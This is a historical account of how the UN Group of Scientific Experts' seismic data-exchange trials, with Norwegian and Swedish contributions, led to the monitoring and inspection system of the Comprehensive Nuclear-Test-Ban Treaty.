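Experts, working alone or in informal groups, wrote papers for the sessions. Ringdal then combined the material into a report that every delegation had to accept. Basham (1977), in *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, a confidential account for the Canadian government, records that the group reached consensus on the first drafts of the remaining chapters at that session. As secretary, Ringdal had some influence because he prepared the text that others had to amend, but any delegation, including a superpower's, could block a sentence it disliked.

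At its tenth session the group divided the detailed work among five study groups. Each had a convenor and a co-convenor from different countries. By March 1986 they were:

| Subject | Convenor from | Co-convenor from |
|---|---|---|
| Stations and networks | Canada | East Germany |
| Brief readings to exchange regularly | West Germany | Czechoslovakia |
| Sending these readings over the weather network | Australia | Japan |
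| Exchanging full records | Norway | Bulgaria |
| Procedures at data centres | Sweden | United States |

Three of the five pairs joined a Western country with a Soviet ally. The Soviet Union itself led none of the study groups.

The conference decides by consensus, but Norway was only an observer and had no say in its decisions. Observer status mattered much less inside the GSE, where a Norwegian was secretary of the whole group and another, Eystein Husebye, led the study group on full records. Over the twenty years, Norway submitted twelve official papers to the conference, according to Ringdal and colleagues, and NORSAR's staff contributed more than 100 scientific and technical papers to the GSE.

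As a full member of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, Sweden could also look after the group's interests there. A later conference record shows that the Swedish delegation proposed the formal decision on the experts' first progress report in 1976. In 1978 it proposed that the group continue.

### The design of 1978

Ericsson presented the group's first full report on 9 March 1978, after five sessions. The group proposed a network of more than fifty seismic observatories that would provide better and more uniform observations than existing exchanges did. Each observatory would report at two levels.

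Level I data were brief measurements of every signal a station detected, which it would send out routinely and as quickly as possible. They included each signal's start time, dominant frequency and amplitude. A typical station might report ten or more events a day. For P waves from distant events, Console adds, analysts were to measure the largest amplitude in the first few seconds and again over the following 25 to 30 seconds.

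Level II data were mainly waveforms, the complete record of how the ground had moved. A station would supply them only when another participant requested them for an event of particular interest.

The division was due to the technology of the time. Seismologists read most measurements from their records by eye and sent them by telex, at a speed that Console gives as 80 bits per second. A digital seismometer that takes 20 readings a second, at 16 bits each, produces 320 bits per second, four times what such a line can carry. A message with an arrival time and an amplitude takes only a few dozen characters.

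The WMO's network would carry the Level I messages to several international data centres, which would process them and make the results available to all participating states. Sweden offered to host one of the centres. In the debate that followed in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Dutch delegate took note of the offer "with great interest" and backed Sweden's call to extend the group's mandate. In May 1978 Knut Frydenlund, the Norwegian foreign minister, told the United Nations that Norway would make NOA available as a monitoring station if states agreed on a treaty.

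The group then turned the outline into instructions that a station's staff could follow. The appendices to the Committee on Disarmament's *Second Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1979) explain how to take each measurement, give codes for sending it and include a sample bulletin. By the third report, which went to the Conference on Disarmament in 1984, experts from 30 countries had taken part under the mandate the group had at the time.

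The design of 1978 closely resembles the detection club. In 1965 Sweden had already suggested routine bulletins, full records on request and the use of the weather network, which is good evidence that a small state shaped the system. The idea was not wholly new even then, since the Swedes themselves had written that existing scientific exchanges already met many of the club's needs. Their contribution was to put a practice that seismologists knew into a form that governments could adopt.

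Ringdal and colleagues regard the 1978 design as the basis of the present International Monitoring System. The two share their main parts, a selected network and data centres that serve all members. But today's main stations send waveforms continuously, whereas the 1978 design provided them only on request, for a few events. To move to continuous transmission, the group first had to overcome Soviet reluctance to exchange waveforms.

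### The workshop of 1985

Norway had a strong interest in waveforms because its new array, NORESS, depended on digital processing, and a list of arrival times would show little of what the array could do. NORSAR's experts reported on NORESS regularly in Geneva, and their papers interested many delegations, so Sten Lundbo, a Norwegian diplomat there, suggested inviting the whole conference to see the array.

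The workshop took place from 4 to 7 June 1985 and drew 84 participants from 41 countries. The Norwegian foreign ministry chartered an aircraft from Geneva, paid for hotels and meals, and provided travel grants for participants from developing countries. At Kjeller, the visitors watched NORSAR's staff process data from NORESS and NOA. They then inspected the instruments and the satellite link at the NORESS site in the forest.

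The United States, which had paid for most of NORESS, wanted a formal opening at the same time as the workshop. Norway held the opening the day before. The American ambassador delivered a letter of congratulation from President Reagan, and senior officials from the US defence and energy departments spoke. The next day Norway hosted the workshop, which included the Soviet Union and its allies. Separating the events allowed Norway to thank its sponsor without making the workshop an American event.

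Svenn Stray, the Norwegian foreign minister, used the workshop to argue that a global network should have high-quality instruments and up-to-date computers and communications. He repeated the offer of NOA and said that NORSAR would stay open to scientists from every country. Norway then reported to the conference that verification had made substantial progress and that the network should use the best technology available when states set it up. It also reported that very small explosions, decoupled explosions and tests just after a large earthquake remained difficult to verify.

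Norway had no say in the conference's decisions, so it could not propose or block a mandate. The workshop was an effective way to influence the agenda because it showed diplomats a working example of what Norway wanted the GSE to adopt. Norway repeated the workshop in February 1990, with 76 participants from 21 countries. The workshop did not immediately change the group's plans because the Soviet Union had not yet agreed to go further.

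### What the Soviet side resisted

Until 1986 the Soviet Union and its allies wanted the GSE to move slowly and in small steps, according to Ringdal and colleagues. For many years Soviet experts did not attend technical workshops outside Geneva. Members disagreed especially about exchanging waveforms, and the group's first worldwide trial, in 1984, used only Level I data.

With Level I data, a station's own staff decided what counted as a signal and how large it was. Anyone with the Level II waveforms could check those decisions and apply new methods to the record. Soviet officials may have disliked waveform exchange because it would have given foreign analysts much more material on Soviet territory and tests.

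In March 1986 the experts said in a progress report that they had been unable to finish their account of the 1984 trial because of "considerable redrafting" (Conference on Disarmament, 1986). They also still disagreed about the group's future work. Some delegations thought it should take into account the state of the talks on a test ban, and called the two "organically linked". Others replied that this was outside the group's technical and scientific responsibilities. The experts did not name the delegations, but the first view is close to the Soviet instructions of 1966, which had treated the detection club as worthwhile if it led to a treaty.

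The change came that July, when Viktor Israelyan, the Soviet ambassador to the conference, said that digital recording and better ways of sending and processing waveforms would make the exchange system significantly more effective. Soviet experts also began to travel. In May 1987 a group that included Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, visited NORSAR. When he saw NORESS at work, he told his colleagues in Russian that it was "amazing", according to a Norwegian diplomat who accompanied them. Chinese experts had made their first visit the previous September.

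The GSE could now redesign its system, and in March 1989 it issued its fifth report, with a new plan that took account of advances in computing and communications since 1978.

Ringdal and colleagues attribute the change in the Soviet position to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, although they had every reason to stress NORSAR's part. The timing of the Norwegian demonstrations makes them a weaker explanation, since the workshop took place a year before Israelyan's statement and Mikhailov saw NORESS ten months after it. The demonstrations probably mattered more later, when the Soviet Union was willing to exchange waveforms and the experts could base a better system on a working array and tested methods.

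### Why the group lasted

Ringdal and colleagues think the GSE succeeded where earlier meetings had failed because its experts could work independently while having a clear mandate from a political body. Other leaders of the group have also credited its long mandates, its freedom to choose its own officers, and the money and staff that national institutions provided.

The conference's records support the point about long mandates only from 1979 onward. The group's first mandate ended with the report of 1978, and Sweden had to ask for another. The mandate it received in August 1979 was still in force in March 1986, thirteen sessions later, so the experts could plan a trial, run it and learn from it without seeking permission each time.

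The claim that the group was independent is harder to accept, because it was independent mainly in matters on which no powerful government had strong views. The experts chose their own chairmen and could discuss technical questions freely, but governments appointed the experts and every report needed unanimous agreement. The long dispute over waveforms eased after an ambassador announced a new policy in Moscow, rather than through technical argument.

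Participation was wide but uneven. In March 1986 experts came from 18 of the conference's 40 members and from six other countries. Of the eight non-aligned states that had called for a commission of scientists in 1962, only Sweden and Egypt took part in that session. Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia and Mexico had not attended any of the first four sessions either. Any member of the conference could join the group, but to have much effect a country needed seismologists and the money to send them, which Sweden and Norway had.

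The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) may have lasted mainly because Sweden wrote terms of reference that did not require the experts to agree on whether a test ban could be verified, or even on whether there should be one. The GSE could therefore continue when other talks failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on an international exchange of seismic data in their own negotiations, as Ringdal (1987) notes, but suspended those talks in 1980. The GSE met again the next year and kept preparing its first trial.

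The same restriction made it easy for governments to support the research without moving closer to a ban. Clark had warned of this in 1976, and ten years later the delegations that wanted to tie the group's work to progress on a treaty were making much the same complaint.

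## The three worldwide trials of seismic data exchange

The Group of Scientific Experts could specify a network on paper, but it had to run tests to find out whether stations in dozens of countries would send usable data on time, and whether a data centre could turn the data into a reliable list of events. It held small exchanges over the weather network in 1980 and 1981 and then ran three worldwide tests.

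| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | from 1 January 1995 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by August 1996 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data | brief readings | readings and pieces of waveform | continuous waveforms from primary stations, pieces on request from auxiliary ones |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | the same three and Canberra | Arlington only |

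The American centre in the 1984 and 1991 trials was in Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington, though the official reports call it Washington. Console notes that the trials relied mainly on natural earthquakes. Earthquakes test the stations, communications and data centres much as an explosion would.

### GSETT-1: readings over the weather network

The group designed GSETT-1 as a test of procedures, to find out whether stations could measure their signals every day, whether the World Meteorological Organization's network could carry the readings, and whether data centres could send back a useful bulletin. Governments chose which stations to offer, and most were in the northern hemisphere, so the test could not show how small an explosion a well-planned network would detect. The group reported the results to the Conference on Disarmament in its *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement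 du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986).

Twenty-seven countries signed up at first. Ten more joined after an appeal, some of them so late that not every centre used their data. The daily routine had three steps:

1. Analysts measured the signals on each station's records. The basic set had 13 measurements. A full analysis of a large event could have more than 50, and only 15 stations attempted it.
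2. A national office put the readings into a standard code and sent them to all three centres.
3. Each centre worked out which readings belonged to the same event and located it. It issued a preliminary list about a week after the event and a final bulletin about a week later.

One analyst per station could usually do the work in an eight-hour day, but local events sometimes overwhelmed the staff. During the test, New Zealand's station at Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus.

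The weather network delivered 74 per cent of the messages to the centres at the first attempt and 83 per cent after repeats. The rate was 96 per cent for Europe and 40 per cent for Peru. At least one centre received 89 per cent of the data from northern stations but 44 per cent from southern ones. Readings from the Norwegian array NOA and Sweden's four stations got through for all 49 days of the main phase, which began on 27 October, while those from Colombia's station got through for less than one day. The group had planned a fourth data centre, in Lima, but it never fully opened because preparation time ran out and the circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic.

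These losses did the most harm where the network already had few stations. The experts had called for more good stations in Africa and South America in their third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), shortly before the test. The group now expected little improvement there until the weather service replaced its slow circuits.

About 30 per cent of the messages were duplicates, and one arrived 24 times. Nearly half did not fully follow the agreed format, so the centres' staff spent hours preparing them for the computer.

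### Three lists of the same earthquakes

Between them the three centres listed 953 different events in the 49 days, from 6 to 34 a day. Their lists differed widely:

| Centre | Events listed | Also on Moscow's list | Also on Stockholm's list | Also on Washington's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 415 | – | 87% | 87% |
| Stockholm | 761 | 47% | – | 80% |
| Washington | 757 | 48% | 80% | – |

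The centres had not received exactly the same data, and they applied different standards. Stockholm and Washington used the same computer program to group the readings, and a seismologist then rejected nearly a fifth of the events it proposed. The program needed few stations, and over the whole test about 40 per cent of the events in each of the two bulletins were based on five stations or fewer. In Moscow an analyst grouped the P waves by hand and located events with a program that was reliable only with more than eight to ten stations.

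Stockholm's list lacked 192 of the 953 events, and Moscow's lacked more than half. It is hard to say how many real events each centre missed, because some of the 953 may never have happened. A program that accepts four or five readings as an event can combine unrelated signals by chance, and the group wanted a closer study of whether such events were real. About half of the signals that stations reported matched no event on any list.

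As a safeguard, the program checked whether the reported signal strengths were plausible given each station's usual noise. This check resembles Ringdal's use of stations that recorded nothing, which the group had recommended for estimating magnitudes in its report of early 1984. However, the noise figures for many stations were only approximate, so Washington chose settings that minimized the check's effect.

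In the last two weeks the centres compared their preliminary lists and explained or corrected the differences. At least 90 per cent of each centre's events then appeared on at least one other centre's list. The comparison was probably not the only reason for this agreement, because the stations and centres were also improving.

Even after this, the positions of about 10 per cent of events remained very uncertain. Nearly all of these events were small and recorded by few stations. Depth estimates were much less certain. For up to 75 per cent of events, the possible error was larger than the estimated depth, so the source could have been shallow. Depths were far more certain for events where analysts had found echoes from the surface.

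The Stockholm centre obtained both a body-wave and a surface-wave magnitude for at most 20 per cent of events above mb 4.5, so nobody could use the mb:Ms test on the rest. GSETT-1 showed that many countries could produce a joint list of earthquakes within two weeks, but the list contained little that would help a government recognise an explosion.

The group recommended digital recording at every station, weekly reports on lost messages and at least six weeks of preparation instead of two. It also wanted the centres to share their data directly. Waveforms would help most in estimating depth and identifying events. Once the Soviet Union had dropped its objections in 1986, the experts could plan a test that included waveforms.

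### GSETT-2: waveforms and four centres

The group agreed on GSETT-2 in 1987 and prepared for it gradually. In the autumn of 1990 it tested the communications and then held a one-week trial with 24 countries, which worked well except for a poor link between Moscow and Washington. By February 1991, when the experts reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), 28 countries had promised to take part, but few were in Africa or South America. Finland and Austria were helping Zambia and Peru to join. The experts regretted the gaps in coverage but decided not to delay GSETT-2.

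In the end, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations, 12 of them arrays, for 42 days. National data centres, with more than 100 staff in all, reported about 65,000 signals. For most stations they also sent the waveform segment around each signal, more than 80,000 segments in total. The national centres' messages came to about 500 megabytes, or 12 megabytes a day. The weather network could not easily carry this much, so many countries used direct computer links or commercial data networks. High-speed links joined the four international centres, but the satellite link between Moscow and Washington was not ready until 29 April, a week into the test.

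The preliminary results, which the group sent to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that August, show how much the technology had improved. Fewer than 2 per cent of the messages had format errors. The centres could use waveforms to check a station's readings, and analysts found several hundred more signals in records they had requested. Depth estimates improved too, though the group had not yet measured by how much. Arrays were valuable for detecting weak events at all distances. Stations on islands and coasts, where the ocean adds background noise, generally contributed far less.

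Station coverage was still very uneven. About half the stations were in or around Europe, where they recorded many quarry blasts and rock bursts in mines, with magnitudes of 1 to 4. Often only one station recorded such an event, which is one reason more than half of the reported signals again matched no event. The larger earthquakes should have lined up along the known boundaries of the Earth's plates, but many locations were scattered well away from them. A fifth of the signals reached the international centres late, and the final bulletins usually came out a day or two after their seven-day deadline. The group decided to recalculate the bulletins without this time pressure before judging the results.

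The most awkward result was that only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins appeared on the lists of all four data centres, even though the centres had fast links and compared their lists every day. Another 20 per cent appeared on three lists. Better communications had not been enough to make the four teams produce the same bulletin, and each team was repeating work the others had done.

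The group came to favour a single centre. Keeping several would have let separate teams expose each other's mistakes and prevented any one government from controlling the only bulletin. But a state that receives four different lists has to decide which to believe, and the centres were most likely to disagree about small events, which matter most for a test ban. With a single centre, national centres that could see the same waveforms would have to check its work.

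GSETT-2 did not test whether the data could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The experts acknowledged that they had not yet addressed this question, although it was "of crucial importance for States". Such a test would have been politically delicate, because their terms of reference left governments to decide whether verification was adequate.

### What the Stockholm centre gave Sweden

In 1984 Sweden was the only country without nuclear weapons that ran an international data centre. Sweden probably benefited mainly from the practice. Swedish scientists received readings from all over the world, matched and located events every day, and saw which procedures failed. A Swede led the group's study of data-centre procedures, so Sweden was trying out rules that it had helped to write. The group also relied on the Stockholm centre's results to compare depth estimates with and without echoes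 and to count events with both magnitudes.

The centre was technically equal to the American one. It listed almost as many events, and it had two independent links to the Swedish weather service, so no messages between them were lost. Because it was neutral, it could also offer an alternative to countries that preferred not to deal with a superpower. Iran, which had no diplomatic relations with the United States, sent its readings to Stockholm by telex, though its reason may have been purely practical. Bolivia, Kenya, Pakistan, Thailand and Zimbabwe sent theirs to Washington.

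Norway never ran a centre, probably because of the expense. Each of the 1984 centres took many person-years to set up, and also needed computers and operating staff. Most of NORSAR's funding was American, and the Norwegian government paid for little of its work. The United States might conceivably have paid for a Norwegian centre, but it already had its own, and a second American-funded centre would not have looked very independent. Norway instead contributed array data and processing methods, which cost it much less.

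The move to a single centre ended Sweden's special position. Dahlman chaired the group when it made the change, which suggests that the Swedish experts cared more about having a better system than about keeping a centre in Sweden, though they may also have had little choice. Sweden could run one of several centres for a few weeks, but a permanent centre for the whole world was a much larger undertaking.

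### GSETT-3: one centre and a permanent network

GSETT-3 was close to a working monitoring system. Primary stations sent their records continuously to the centre in Arlington, so it no longer depended on station staff to notice signals. Computers at the centre searched the records, grouped the signals into events and requested further records from auxiliary stations, by telephone line or over the internet. Analysts then corrected the results and issued a reviewed bulletin for each day. Svein Mykkeltveit of NORSAR was a convenor of the planning. As of August 1994, the plan was to have 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations.

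By August 1996 the network had 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations in 49 countries. Other countries helped in other ways, such as providing data from their national networks, which brought the total to 60 countries. NOA was not among the primary stations at first. According to *A comparison of the NORSAR array monthly bulletin* (Mykkeltveit, 1995), NORSAR was replacing NOA's electronics in the autumn of 1995 and planned to connect it afterwards.

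The group summed up the first year and a half in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996). The centre had run since 1 January 1995 with only minor interruptions, and the group concluded that a single centre of this size could collect and analyse the volume of seismic data expected under a treaty. This does not prove that one centre was more accurate than four would have been, because the stations, communications and software had also changed.

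Console reports that the reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events from January 1995 to February 2000. That is about 53 a day, compared with 19 a day on the combined lists of 1984. Two organisations that publish worldwide earthquake lists, one American and one international, used the bulletins to markedly improve their own lists. These are good signs that most of the events were real, but a count of events cannot show how many the network missed.

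The experts described the network's ability to detect and locate events as very uneven in 1996. They expected it to become more even as the missing stations joined, and computer simulations supported this. Locations would also need calibration, which means correcting the expected travel times of waves for the rock in each region. Several other faults remained:

- The methods for estimating depth and surface-wave magnitude, both weak since 1984, still needed work.
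- The automatic programs produced too many false events, and the group thought analysts would always have to review the results.
- Each country had arranged its own link to the centre, which cost more than a common system would have.
- The internet was cheap but raised doubts about security and reliability, and the centre still needed a way to confirm that nobody had altered a station's data.

The group had already begun to correct some of these problems during the test. New software improved the detection and grouping of signals. The centre stopped using stations outside the planned treaty network in areas where that network was nearly complete, so that the trial came closer to the real system. The group also held regional workshops in Argentina and South Africa to recruit countries from the areas with the fewest stations, and Indonesia offered to host another. The centre, though built for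 seismology, also began to receive data from sound waves and radioactivity.

### American money and control of the centre

The United States hosted and paid for the Arlington centre. If it had stopped paying, the trial would probably have ended, because no other country was running a centre that could take over. Paying for the centre also gave the Americans the most influence over daily decisions, such as which faults the programmers fixed first.

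They had less control over the methods. The centre grouped signals automatically using a form of generalized beamforming, a Norwegian method, and NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* describes a prototype that its staff developed for the centre to monitor detection thresholds around the world. Visiting scientists from many countries helped to develop, run and evaluate the centre. The expert group had working groups for planning, operations and evaluation, and produced about 1,000 pages of documentation on how the system should work.

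As with NORSAR's open data, seismologists elsewhere could obtain the records behind the bulletin and check it. This protected countries with such seismologists, including Sweden and Norway, much more than countries that only received the bulletin. The group recommended that once the treaty's own centre took over, independent experts from outside it should also regularly review its procedures and results.

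The Arlington centre handed the software over to the treaty's data centre in Vienna in a series of releases, the last in early 2002. Many of the analysts and engineers who had trained in Arlington later worked on the treaty's monitoring system.

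## How negotiators turned the trials into a monitoring system

In August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament gave one of its committees a mandate to negotiate a complete test ban. The Cold War was over, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing by the end of 1992. The negotiations ran in Geneva from 1994 to August 1996, with one working group on verification and another on legal and institutional questions. Norway's diplomats took part in both, and NORSAR's seismologists helped them with verification.

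The delegates had to settle which technologies to use, where to put the stations, how far the new organisation should go in interpreting the records, and how inspections would work.

### Five networks

Seismology had a long head start. In December 1993, before the talks began, the conference's members agreed to take account of the work of the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). In March 1994 the group presented its plan for GSETT-3, the trial that began in 1995. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the negotiators realised that the treaty organisation could take over the trial's data centre and processing methods directly, which would save a lot of money.

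Late in 1994 the negotiators set up an expert group to design the International Monitoring System (IMS). Peter Marshall, a British seismologist, chaired it, and many of its members also belonged to the GSE. They agreed on five networks:

| Network | Stations | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | waves in the ground, sent to the data centre continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | the same, sent on request |
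| Radionuclide | 80 | radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | sound in the oceans |

That makes 321 stations. Sixteen laboratories that can re-examine samples from the radionuclide stations bring the total to 337 facilities.

Marshall's group took most of the primary seismic stations from GSETT-3, and the GSE proposed the auxiliary ones. Countries had shared little knowledge of the other technologies, so the experts first had to explain to one another what each method could do. Yet they had largely agreed on all the networks by the end of 1995, so twenty years of joint trials were probably not essential to reaching agreement. But the other networks followed the seismic model, so their designers did not have to work out from scratch how stations, a data centre and governments should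 work together.

The delegates also considered satellites and sensors to detect the flash and radio pulse of an explosion in the air. A satellite system for the treaty was far too expensive, and many delegations preferred to leave satellites to national technical means, the monitoring tools that individual states own.

### Jan Mayen

Norway wanted one primary station in the north and another in the south, and the other delegations agreed. ARCESS, now spelled ARCES, was the obvious choice for the north. For the south they chose the large array NOA over NORESS because NOA had a longer history and more records of nuclear explosions. NORESS, the model for small arrays in several other countries, did not become part of the network.

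By late 1995 Marshall thought he had agreement on 119 of the 128 auxiliary stations the GSE had proposed. China then asked for an extra hydroacoustic station north of Norway. Russia refused, perhaps because underwater microphones there might also pick up its submarines. Other countries did not want to change a network they had already agreed on. Marshall called a break for consultations.

Ringdal and Mykkeltveit represented NORSAR in the expert group. They and their colleagues at home looked for a substitute. Sound from an explosion can travel a long way through a layer of the ocean that traps it. When it hits a steep shore, some of it continues through the rock as a seismic wave. Seismologists call this wave a T-phase (for "tertiary") because it arrives after the P and S waves. New Zealand had recorded T-phases from French nuclear tests with a seismometer on the island of Rarotonga.

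When the session resumed, Norway offered a seismic station on its Arctic island of Jan Mayen that could record T-phases. The station would belong to the auxiliary seismic network, so the hydroacoustic list could stay unchanged, and China would still get an instrument that could pick up sound from the northern seas. The other delegations accepted gratefully, and the auxiliary network reached its final total of 120 stations.

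This account comes from the men who made the offer and concerns only one of the 321 stations, but it clearly shows how expertise could give a small state influence over the design. Norway had a suitable island, and its delegates knew enough seismology to devise a solution during a break in the meeting, which diplomats without scientists beside them would have found very difficult.

### Russia's complaint about Novaya Zemlya

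In January 1996 Russia proposed a bigger change, which was to put primary stations at the test sites of all five recognised nuclear powers: Nevada, which Britain also used; Lop Nor in China; Mururoa in the French Pacific; and Novaya Zemlya in Russia. Powerful arrays, many of them Norwegian, surrounded Novaya Zemlya, and Russian officials believed that the planned network would monitor it better than any other test site. They were especially unhappy that coverage of the American site in Nevada was weaker. They did not ask for any Nordic station to be removed.

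Some delegations feared that the whole list of stations would come apart. The five nuclear powers then agreed among themselves to rearrange the network around two of the sites:

- Near Nevada, they added a primary array at Mina, about 250 km from the test site, and downgraded a primary station in California to auxiliary.
- Near Lop Nor, they upgraded the auxiliary station at Makanchi, in Kazakhstan close to the Chinese border, to a primary array, and downgraded a primary station at Aktyubinsk in western Kazakhstan.

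The number of primary stations stayed at 50, but the change affected detection, because the data centre searches for events only in the continuous records of primary stations. Auxiliary stations help to locate events that the primary stations have already detected. The array at Makanchi is close to the site where the United States alleges that China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020.

Norwegian arrays had helped to create the imbalance that Russia complained about, but the small states had no part in correcting it. Norway had been able to help at Jan Mayen because China and Russia needed a way out of their dispute, but the nuclear powers negotiated the coverage of their own test sites with one another.

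### From a station to a government

A small explosion on Novaya Zemlya would pass through the system roughly as follows:

1. The P wave reaches ARCES after about two and a half minutes, the Finnish array FINESS after almost four, and NOA after almost five. All three are primary stations and send their records continuously to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna.
2. Computers there detect the signals, work out that they have a common source and calculate a first location.
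3. The centre requests records from auxiliary stations, such as the arrays on Spitsbergen and at Hagfors, and uses them to improve the location.
4. Analysts check the result, correct it and put the event in a reviewed bulletin.
5. The centre applies standard tests, such as depth and mb:Ms, and issues a second, "screened" bulletin without the events that look natural.
6. Each country's national data centre receives the bulletins and can also obtain the original records. In Norway this is NORSAR, which advises the government on what the event was.

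If radioactive gas or particles escape, the wind may carry them to a radionuclide station days later, and detecting them there could prove that the explosion was nuclear.

### Why states judge the events

Delegations made clear early in the negotiations that member states should make the final judgement about an event. Sweden's detection club of 1965 and the Soviet conditions of 1966 had both included this idea. This arrangement suits a nuclear power because no international official can formally accuse it of testing. It also protects the organisation from having to accuse one of the governments that pay for it.

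The treaty is rather vague about how the centre should screen events, and delegates in Vienna have since had to work out the details. The screened bulletin narrows the search, but an event that remains on it may still be an earthquake that was too small or too poorly recorded for the screening tests to exclude.

All member states can obtain the same records, but some are better able to interpret them than others. When Norway's parliament approved ratification in 1999, it wanted the country to act as if the treaty were already in force. NORSAR has therefore sent the government its own assessments of nuclear tests and other events, including details that the staff in Vienna have no mandate to provide. Ringdal and colleagues warn that developing countries may find it hard to build this expertise. A government without it has to rely on other countries' analyses, and may have little basis for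 choosing between them when they conflict.

States like Norway and Sweden benefit because the international organisation's data centre cannot decide whether an event was a nuclear test. If it could, other governments would have less reason to ask what NORSAR thought. NORSAR's staff are not neutral when they stress how much national expertise matters, but the treaty's rules support their view.

### On-site inspection

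The treaty's last resort is an on-site inspection. It becomes available only once the treaty is in force, and works in four steps:

1. A state that suspects a test should first make every effort to clear the matter up, including by seeking an explanation from the country where the event took place.
2. If it is not satisfied, it can ask the organisation's Executive Council for an inspection. It may use data from the monitoring system, from its own national technical means, or both.
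3. The council has 51 members, elected for two years, and at least 30 of them must vote in favour.
4. Inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. They can choose from more than a dozen techniques and may finally drill into a suspected explosion cavity for radioactive samples.

The council then considers the inspectors' report. If it finds a violation, states may take collective measures, such as sanctions through the United Nations.

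These rules avoid both the automatic inspections that the United States wanted around 1960 and the veto that the Soviet Union wanted. Under the treaty, no single state can block an inspection, but a request fails if 22 council members vote against it or abstain. A suspected country with enough allies could therefore prevent an inspection.

Ringdal and colleagues expect these votes to be the most consequential decisions the future organisation makes. Expertise would help here too, because a state that wants an inspection must present a convincing technical case to 50 other governments. A state may be reluctant to reveal how good its secret sensors are, so Ringdal and colleagues expect such cases to rest mainly on open data. This should favour countries like Norway, whose seismic records are already open.

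Inspectors may search no more than 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 km, so they need an accurate location. The first locations that Norway calculated from a single small array had a median error of 30 km, which would often have sent inspectors to the wrong place. A network locates events more accurately, but only once analysts have calibrated it for the rock in each region. In 1999 Ringdal began to lead an international calibration effort, with five annual workshops in Oslo for specialists from about twenty countries.

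The treaty organisation already practises inspections. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a field exercise in Namibia, as Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, explained in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). The planners placed evidence of an imaginary nuclear test at the site. One team played the inspectors, and others played the inspected country and the states that had requested the search.

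### The rule of 44 ratifications

The negotiators probably fought hardest over the conditions for the treaty to enter into force. Many had expected it to require only a set number of ratifications, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the same conference had recently completed and which needed 65. By 1996 that convention was close to 65 without the United States and Russia, which had most of the chemical weapons. Most delegations did not want a test ban to start without the nuclear powers and the countries that might soon join them.

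Negotiators wanted a neutral way to decide which countries must all ratify the treaty before it could take effect, so that they could avoid arguing over individual countries. They chose the 44 members of the conference that had nuclear reactors, according to a list from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty names them in an annex.

The formula covered every country the negotiators were worried about, but it also let any of the 44 hold up the treaty. Norway is on the list, so its ratification was formally as necessary as that of the United States. This gave Norway no real leverage, because it wanted the treaty and could not credibly threaten to stay out.

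### From Geneva to New York

On 29 July 1996, the committee's chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, opened the final round of talks on a complete draft. China carried out its last nuclear test that month, and France had carried out its last in January. India wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to disarm within a fixed period, and objected to the 44-state rule, under which the treaty could not take effect unless India ratified it. When the other states did not accept its proposals, India refused to let the treaty list monitoring stations on its territory. The treaty still counts the four stations planned there, but gives their country and location as "to be determined".

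Ramaker slightly changed the rule for decisions in the Executive Council and presented a final text on 14 August. Most delegations strongly supported it, but the committee could act only by consensus, and some countries objected, India and Iran most vocally. The supporters then bypassed the committee. Belgium submitted Ramaker's text to the conference as a national paper, and Australia put the same text before the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 10 September the assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and five abstentions.

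The General Assembly could adopt the treaty over India's objection, but it left the 44-state rule in place, so India could still keep the treaty from entering into force.

Bill Clinton, the American president, signed first, on 24 September, and 71 states had signed by the end of the day. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the prime minister, signed for Norway that day. She told the newspaper *Aftenposten* that it was particularly satisfying to hear others recognise Norway's long effort.

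### Building the system in Vienna

The states that had signed the treaty set up a Preparatory Commission to build the verification system before the treaty took effect. People usually mean this commission and its staff when they refer to the CTBTO. At the commission's first meeting, in New York in November 1996, delegations quarrelled over who would get the senior posts, so they could not appoint an executive secretary, approve a budget for the first months or sign the hosting agreement with Austria.

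The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, asked Ola Dahlman, who had led the GSE since 1983, to work out an agreement on verification. Dahlman recruited Mykkeltveit and later Hein Haak of the Netherlands. For three months they consulted delegations in Geneva, mainly about a work programme, while other consultations settled the dispute over posts. When the meeting resumed in March 1997, the commission approved its structure and created Working Group B, chaired by Dahlman, to deal with verification. Ten staff began work in Vienna that month. There were 95 by the end of the year and about 260 four years later.

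Dahlman led Working Group B until 2006, Haak until 2015, and Joachim Schulze, a German expert, until the end of 2020. The group recommends decisions to the full commission, which has nearly always accepted them. In the early years, the group settled the technical requirements for stations and the plans for building them before the staff could start buying equipment.

Much of the group's detailed work takes place under "task leaders", experts who each chair the discussions on one subject. Ringdal was a task leader until 2016 and Mykkeltveit until 2019, and Kværna was still one in 2021. Task leaders stay on their own country's payroll, so only states that can spare an expert can put one forward. In the early years, up to three meetings ran at once. The group stopped holding parallel meetings only in 2013, mainly so that small delegations could attend everything.

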